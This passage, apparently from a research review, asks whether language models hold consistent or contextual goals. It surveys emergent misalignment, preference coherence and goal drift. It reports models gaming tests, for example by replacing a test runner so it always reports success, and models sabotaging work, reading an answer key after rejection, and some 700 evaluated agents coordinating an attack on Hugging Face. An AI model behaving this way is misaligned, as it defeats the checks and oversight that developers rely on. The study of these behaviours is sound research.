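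A similar experiment trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the training examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent when it was told to write its answers to the same questions as Python strings, although none of the questions was about programming.

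Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can change a model's general tendencies and create others tied to features of the context. A toy model shows why the rest of the training data matters. Suppose misbehaviour in chat equals a general tendency, and misbehaviour in coding contexts equals that tendency plus one specific to coding. Training on insecure code pushes misbehaviour in coding contexts to 2, and training on harmless chat pushes misbehaviour in chat to 0. When changing either tendency would help reach these values, training changes both equally.

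| Training | General tendency | Extra tendency in coding contexts | Total in chat | Total in coding contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Insecure code, then harmless chat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Insecure code mixed with harmless chat | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first row matches Betley and colleagues' finding that misbehaviour was broad but more common in coding contexts. In the second row, chat training removes the general tendency but not the extra one, because chat never activates it. Real models misbehaved less than this. After fine-tuning on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in only 0.41 per cent of cases with the Python instruction, though this was still about ten times the rate without it.

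Fine-tuning on the educational version of the insecure code, which had served as a control, also made GPT-4.1 misaligned in some contexts. The model behaved well on the standard questions, but when Dubiński and colleagues wrapped those questions in a request for class materials, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

Trained behaviour can depend on cues that have little to do with meaning. In inoculation prompting, developers sometimes try to limit the effect of bad training examples by adding an instruction that accounts for them. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that had taught GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question used a special answer format. During fine-tuning, they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler when given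 the answer format alone, but did so in nearly all their answers when the training instruction was included. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring the persona back. A model that had understood the training instruction as permission should have avoided the persona when told this, so these models seem to have tied the persona partly to the instruction's wording. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues more generally that a technique may appear to stop a trait from spreading when the model has only tied the trait to a pattern in its training prompts.

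These cues suggest a mixture of local and general mechanisms. A crude rule about fish or Python strings determines whether the misbehaviour appears, but when it appears, it extends to questions about money, history and personal wishes.

### Cheating on programming tasks

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, a fault that can arise in ordinary training, without artificial data such as poisonous recipes. A model rewarded for passing software tests, for example, may learn to tamper with the tests instead of solving the problem. The team first taught a model about such tricks, through either invented documents or its instructions, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic uses for its own models.

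The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. The researchers then gave it safety training on conversations, with rewards based on human preferences. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70 per cent of the earlier effect remained in tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools.

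This study supports both sides. Training rewarded only cheating on programming tasks, yet sabotage appeared elsewhere, which separate local rules would not explain. Safety training in chat did not weaken the misconduct in agentic work, though it should have if the misconduct came from a single disposition. As the second row of the table shows, these findings could both be true if the programming tasks strengthened a general tendency and one specific to agentic work, and the chat training corrected only the general one.

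The results are also consistent with the model having kept a single bad objective and hidden it in chat, where misbehaving had brought lower rewards. Hiding is a poor explanation for the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained, because a model hiding its aims would have no reason to reveal them when asked for a Python string. MacDiarmid's model could learn a more useful distinction, between conversations that safety training covered and tasks that it didn't. More diverse safety training reduced the misalignment, which fits the account in the table but could also fit a hidden goal that training eventually affected.

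Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute trained open models on programming contests with three possible hacks (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). Many models learned to cheat, but they did not consistently become broadly misaligned. In one of the worst runs, the small model Olmo-7B had an average misalignment rate of 12.8 per cent across six tests. Most of this came from a test of whether it would frame a colleague, which it failed 65 per cent of the time. Its rate on a version of Betley and colleagues' questions was 2.5 per cent. Two of the larger models became more misaligned after reading the invented documents, before they had been rewarded for cheating, so the documents may cause some of the spread.

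In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wide range of programming tasks without the documents, leaving the models to find hacks for themselves. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and at one point replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both models also cheated in some unfamiliar environments, but training caused essentially no increase in misalignment on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests.

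Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models had learned a set of hacks instead of a general drive for reward. A model with such a drive should exploit any environment where it can. In a maze task, the trained models could have searched the files for the code that calculated the reward and exploited it. They exploited the code the few times they came across it, but they rarely looked. The same two models were capable of broad misalignment, since they developed it when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples. The variety of hacks may have made local strategies more useful than a single identity as a cheat, although the researchers also say that their training may have been too weak to produce anything more general.

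### Whether a persona is a goal

Most tests of emergent misalignment can't show whether a model has a learned goal, because they grade a single answer to a question. A model can recommend robbing a bank without pursuing a goal. Agentic tests provide better evidence because they examine actions, such as sabotage, but they rarely check whether a model finds another way to the same outcome when its first attempt fails.

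A persona might be mainly a style. Wang and colleagues' finding that sarcasm was important among their features supports this, as does the difference Li and colleagues found between advice and code. But style alone does not easily explain why a model trained to cheat would sabotage work that nobody had asked it to comment on.

It could also be a bundle of heuristics that tend to occur together because they appear together in stories about villains. If so, different kinds of training should produce different mixes of these heuristics, and they do. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models and 13 data sets. Models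 with similar overall rates of misbehaviour often misbehaved in very different ways.

The persona can also be inconsistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model separately on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice almost always chose the misaligned description. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they gave a harmful answer to at least 65 per cent of the test questions within ten attempts. When asked to identify its own answers, the insecure-code version recognised 97 per cent of the harmless ones but only 14 per cent of the harmful ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026)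 reports that fine-tuned models give less stable answers even when the question and persona stay the same.

None of this rules out a goal, since people with firm goals can also describe themselves badly. One could test for a goal by separating harmful advice from harmful results. Suppose a user tells a model fine-tuned on bad financial advice that they will do the opposite of whatever it recommends. If the model has the goal of making the user lose money, it should recommend a sound investment. If it has only learned to talk like someone who gives bad advice, it will probably recommend a terrible investment, and the user will profit by doing the opposite.

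## Measured consistency of large models' preferences, errors and conduct

One piece of terrible financial advice can't show whether a model has the goal of making the user lose money, but thousands of choices might at least show whether its ranking of outcomes is stable. Several groups have collected such choices from large language models, and others have measured how consistently models fail and how well agents keep to a goal.

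### Fitting a utility function to stated preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as getting a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each state.

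They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce these frequencies. In their method, the utility of an outcome varies from one question to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x 76 per cent of the time. When one set of averages and variances fits the model's choices across many pairs, its answers are coherent in the sense that they reflect consistent trade-offs.

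The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular (x preferred to y, y to z and z to x), compared with the quarter expected if a coin toss decided each pair. The larger models also valued a lottery at close to the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. They valued the first step in short, invented sequences of events roughly according to where it was likely to lead, but not when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

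The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is a better test than asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", because it has to come up with the answer itself. However, it still tests what the model writes rather than what it does.

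Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow, roughly as people who expect consolidation would predict. The models' rankings of outcomes became more alike with scale, and the researchers suspect this is because the models' training text overlaps. That text could also explain the consistency, since a model that had learned from it how good people generally consider each outcome could answer consistently without steering towards any of them. The main results also come from one short prompt, so they are weak evidence about whether the same ranking would hold halfway through a longer task, such as making a purchase.

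*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The basic result held up well, as the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and kind of outcome. But the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so a ranking can predict a model's answers well without showing what would motivate the model.

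### The effect of the question's format

If a model has a preference, it should not change with the layout of the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answers, or told the model to reply with a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A researcher who wanted to know which country a model most resembles could get a different result by numbering the answers from 4 to 1.

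Mazeika and colleagues' procedure reduces the effect of option order by averaging over both orders. But after averaging, a model that always answers "A" looks the same as a model with no preference between the two outcomes, because both choose each outcome half the time.

Results can also depend on whether the model is forced to choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues report the alarming result that GPT-4o seemed willing to give up about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan and colleagues report that the paper's high-level findings do not replicate when a model may also answer that it is indifferent. This is a serious problem for claims about which values a model has, but less so for the claim that models are coherent, because a model that valued all lives equally would have a perfectly consistent utility function, and a simpler one than the ten-to-one ratio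 suggests.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

A fitted utility function describes the choices a model has made. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) asked whether the preferences extend to new cases that differ in a simple way. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, which gave ladders of seven steps. A ladder might run, for example, from a treatment that barely relieves chronic pain to one that cures it. The researchers compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, and recorded how often the tested model chose the step. Against any one statement, the seven win rates should never fall as the outcome improves:

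p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Suppose the unrelated statement is that a new national park opens. If the model chooses the weak treatment over the park and the park over the cure, its preferences are circular, because it will also choose the cure over the weak treatment when it compares them directly. When shown two steps of the same ladder, the tested models chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average, but only 59.5 per cent of the curves never fell.

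| Model | Curves that never fell, reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller Mini version whether reasoning was on or off, and the old, small Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0 per cent. These results count against the claim that coherence rises steadily with scale. Ajayi and colleagues add that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

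The test is strict because one dip anywhere in the seven steps makes a curve fail. If seven different win rates were randomly ordered, only 1 curve in 5,040 would pass, so even the weak scores reflect a lot of order. In a separate analysis, an outcome's position on its ladder helped predict held-out choices for 95.1 per cent of ladders. The models respond to how good an outcome is, but their responses don't always produce a complete ranking.

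The test is also lenient because a flat curve passes. A model that chose the park over every treatment, including the cure, would have a win rate of 0 at every step. It could have a firm priority, or it could be ignoring how good the treatment is. Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table and notably flat curves. With reasoning on, only 58.0 per cent of its comparisons showed a statistically clear trend across the steps, against an average of 77.2 per cent for all the models.

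Turning reasoning on raised the pass rates of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points. But the share of comparisons with a clear trend fell in all three, from 77.2 to 66.3 per cent in the full GPT-5.4, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves rather than better ordering. Ajayi and colleagues interpret reasoning as helping a model use evaluations it already has, because the gains were small on the topics where models were least consistent.

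Those topics could help explain how the inconsistency arises. With reasoning on, 89 per cent of curves about life and species passed, but only 39 per cent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the text models learn from contains more disagreement about freedom and religion. If so, a model may have learned several standards and apply different ones depending on the wording, which would be closer to contextual goals than to random noise. But this is only a hypothesis, because just three ladders concerned personal freedom and one concerned religion.

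Reasoning has not made models' choices more consistent in every experiment. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models with 8 to 9 billion parameters for position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in the prompt. When the models explained their reasoning before choosing, this bias grew about threefold or more in three of them and changed direction in the fourth. An earlier section proposed giving a model more time to reason to test whether one overall goal governs its local drives. So far, reasoning has made some models' trade-offs more consistent but has increased position bias in others.

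### How consistently models make errors

People who worry about a single misaligned goal expect a capable model to fail in the same direction again and again. A model could also fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure is more common by running models repeatedly on the same tasks. They divide a model's error into two parts:

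error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the target, and variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the target is 0. A model that always answers +4 has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 0, so it scores 0. A model that answers +4 and −4 equally often has a squared bias of 0 and a variance of 16, so it scores 1, even though both models miss the target by 4 every time. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that works on probabilities, and alternative versions gave similar results.

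The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on difficult science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In most experiments, they collected at least 30 answers per question. They also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

The most consistent finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer runs on the same question, split at the median length. Errors were more incoherent in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both.

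Allowing models more reasoning, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. So extra reasoning doesn't by itself seem to make errors less consistent. An unusually long run may instead be a sign that something has gone wrong, as when a person keeps writing after losing track of a proof.

Averaging several independent answers also lowers the score. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 12, which gives a score of 0.75. Averaging four independent answers leaves the bias unchanged but cuts the variance to 3, so the score falls to 3/7, or 0.43. However, an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't go back and average four attempts.

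The results on scale were mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In the transformers that imitated an optimiser, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, which means that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In a survey, one group of people ranked various AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent were ranked less coherent, but this is evidence about people's impressions and only weak evidence about networks.

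Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their blog post about the study, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry about models that consistently pursue a badly chosen goal because training rewarded it.

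This is some evidence that the errors on these tasks don't come from a single wrong goal, but it doesn't favour contextual goals. If a model gives a different wrong answer each time it sees the same science question, the natural explanation is that it doesn't know the answer.

### Criticism of the measure

The paper drew much criticism, some of it about the word "incoherence". People ordinarily call an agent incoherent when it works against itself, but error-incoherence only concerns how much errors vary between runs. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, acknowledges that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0. Another member of the team agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for AI safety. The team then revised the blog post to clarify that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors.

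The score is a ratio, so it also does not measure the size of the error. A model with a squared bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 scores 0.999, and critics asked why such a score should reassure anyone who fears that the model will coherently pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that any unintended goal of such a model would at least not stay the same across runs and over time, unless training had rewarded that goal directly. This reply is reasonable for typical behaviour on the tested tasks. But a model could behave erratically on most prompts and consistently pursue one harmful outcome on a rare kind of prompt, and that behaviour would barely affect a score summed over all prompts.

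Another objection is that long runs may end in more varied answers than short ones because of the question. For some questions, a short argument can make only one answer look plausible, while longer arguments can make several look plausible. Any competent reasoner would then give more varied answers in long runs, even when the runs compared are on the same question. This is a good objection, and the experiments don't rule it out.

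A study of probability judgements found no such link with length. If a delivery is late either because of snow or for some other reason, the law of total probability requires

P(late) = P(late | snow) × P(snow) + P(late | no snow) × P(no snow)

*Latent Coherence* (2026) measures how far seven models' answers depart from this law. The researchers worded the same questions in different ways and checked whether wordings that drew out more reasoning changed how coherent the answers were. The correlation was between −0.08 and +0.13 for every model, and none of these values was clearly different from zero. One of the two studies measures errors in repeated answers and the other measures whether several answers fit together, but neither shows that longer reasoning makes models incoherent in general.

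Sohl-Dickstein and the critics also disagree about how coherence changes with model size. The critics say that it stayed the same or rose with size in most of the experiments. He says that it clearly fell in two cases, the survey and the imitated optimiser, and that the language-model benchmarks were mixed. His more modest conclusion, that larger models do not reliably make more consistent errors, seems right on either count.

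Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimising a fixed objective, so nobody should expect coherent optimisers without considerable effort. Critics reply that the same is true of every useful ability, and that AI companies are making a considerable effort to build systems that can complete long tasks. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the first point, but responds to the second that companies work to reduce total error and put no particular pressure on how it divides into bias and variance.

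Some critics think the study assumes that models don't hide bad goals. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a model hiding a bad goal would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its errors would be mostly bias. He is right about the errors it makes, but if it answers correctly whenever it might be under test, it makes no errors in those cases for the measure to classify.

### What resampling one prompt cannot detect

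For the dispute about contextual goals, the main difficulty is that the score depends on whether researchers pool answers from different contexts. Suppose that, with the target still at 0, a model always answers +4 in one context and −4 in another. Within each context the variance is 0, so the model scores 0 and looks perfectly coherent. If a researcher pools the answers from both contexts, their average is 0, their variance is 16 and the score is 1, the same as for a model that picks +4 or −4 at random.

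The purchasing network might, for example, spend £4 too little on every order when an invoice is in view and £4 too much when a manager has asked for something. A hundred runs with either prompt alone would give a hundred identical errors. Someone who tested only one prompt would conclude that the network had one consistent bias, while someone who mixed the two would conclude that it was erratic.

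The two explanations come apart if the researcher keeps the contexts separate and divides the variance further:

total variance = average variance within contexts + variance between the contexts' averages

| Behaviour | Within contexts | Between contexts | Score in each context | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +4 or −4 at random | 16 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +4 in one context, −4 in the other | 0 | 16 | 0 | 1 |

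Running one prompt many times cannot detect contextual goals. The researcher has to compare contexts that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter to a model with a single goal. In their multiple-choice experiments, Hägele and colleagues varied the worked examples shown before each question. If a model's answers changed systematically with those examples, their method would have counted the change as variance. They were not looking for such patterns, and they calculated variance for each question separately before adding up the results. An agent that always favours X in red rooms and Y in blue ones would get a perfect consistency score if each room counted as a separate question.

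Even a large variance between contexts wouldn't prove that a model has several goals, because differences in skill or belief could also produce it.

### Comparing an agent's moves with its own map

Failures that come from mistaken beliefs can look like failures to pursue a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to separate the two. The researchers used probes to read a rough map of a grid world from a model's activity. They then worked out the best move on this map to see whether the model's wrong moves in the real grid would have been right if the map were accurate.

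On average, 57.9 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's wrong moves were right according to the decoded map, ranging from 88.4 per cent in fairly open grids to 37.4 per cent in the densest mazes. This suggests that many of the failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, the agent had only four possible moves, so some wrong moves would match a wrong map by chance. Overall, the real grid accounted for the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. The researchers could explain more moves by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

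The researchers also tested whether the agent would be drawn to something that looked like a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the target in every run. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the target, and one of them had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs and reached the target in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same maze without a key.

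This resembles how the small agents hoarded keys they didn't need, except that nobody had rewarded this model for collecting keys in these mazes. The researchers suggest that it learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in a game. The association could be a weak contextual goal that the sight of a key activates, or a habit of moving towards keys. Blocking the direct route to the key would help distinguish the two, because only an agent with the goal of getting the key would have a reason to find another route.

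The evidence that the agent uses the map to choose its moves is also incomplete. In preliminary patching experiments, the researchers could change the agent's moves only by replacing its activity in every layer at once. Changing a single layer had no effect at the places they tested, including those where probes had successfully read the map.

### Keeping a goal through a long task

An agent that pursues its goal well for twenty moves can still drift from it over several hours. This goal drift can be random or in a consistent direction. Suppose each action pushes an agent 1 unit off course, to the left or right at random. After 100 actions, its average position over many runs is still on course, but the variance is 100. If each action instead pushes it 0.1 units to the right, every run is 10 units off after 100 actions, so the squared bias is 100. The expected squared error is the same in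 both cases, but error-incoherence is 1 in the first, where the error is all variance, and 0 in the second, where it is all bias.

Hägele and colleagues found that software repair runs with more actions had less consistent results, which resembles the first case. Their measure records which tests the finished program passed, so it can't show whether an agent lost track of the task partway through or kept trying and failed.

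In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues tested goal drift by giving language-model agents a goal in their instructions and then putting them under pressure from competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. As the context grew longer, the models became more likely to continue patterns in it, and this tendency correlated with drift. That seems more like a heuristic getting stronger than an agent reconsidering its goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and newer agents may keep to their goals for longer.

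Events during a task can also change an agent's conduct. In an experiment in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, researchers repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers. The model expressed more frustration, and the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Further training on its own worked solutions reduced both effects, even when the researchers gave it an identical history of rejection. They call these results preliminary.

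A run that started without this history would not have shown the rule-breaking. The change in conduct does not necessarily mean that the model's goal changed. Its goal may have been an accepted answer all along, and it may have turned to the key only when honest attempts kept failing. Alternatively, repeated rejection may activate a different influence, as the sight of alcohol does in the drinker whose other shards are against drinking. To test this, a researcher could make it clear to the model that answers from the key will also be rejected. If the model then stopped reading the key, that would suggest it had been using the key to get its answers accepted.

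The same review notes that the further a model has drifted from its usual persona, the more readily it complies with harmful requests. A purchasing agent that refuses a fraudulent order in a short test might therefore accept it hours into a real job, if its persona has drifted by then.

### Many agents in one incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This is the largest case so far of agents acting together against their developer's intentions, and it occurred outside any study of goals. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that the agents had been in contact with one another although they were supposed to work in isolation. METR inferred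 that their main motive was to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

Such a split shows that the same kind of misconduct can spread through a large group of agents, and that many of them can work towards one result for a time. It doesn't show that the 700 had a common goal that the other 500 lacked. All 1,200 may have had the same goal, but only some got the opportunity or the message that made an attack seem useful. Or they may have had several contextual goals, with different ones active in different agents. Some may have continued what others had started. Because the agents could influence each other, their actions are not 700 independent pieces of evidence.

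The inferred motive leaves the same uncertainty. Understanding how an evaluation is scored could help an agent get a high score, finish its task or avoid detection, so agents with different goals could agree on it. Investigators would learn more by placing copies of one agent in matched situations, with and without messages from other agents, in an environment where they could do no harm. If copies given identical inputs split in the same proportion, chance would explain the split. If only the copies that saw the messages joined in, the context would be the cause, and investigators could then change what the agents stood to gain to see which outcome they were working towards.
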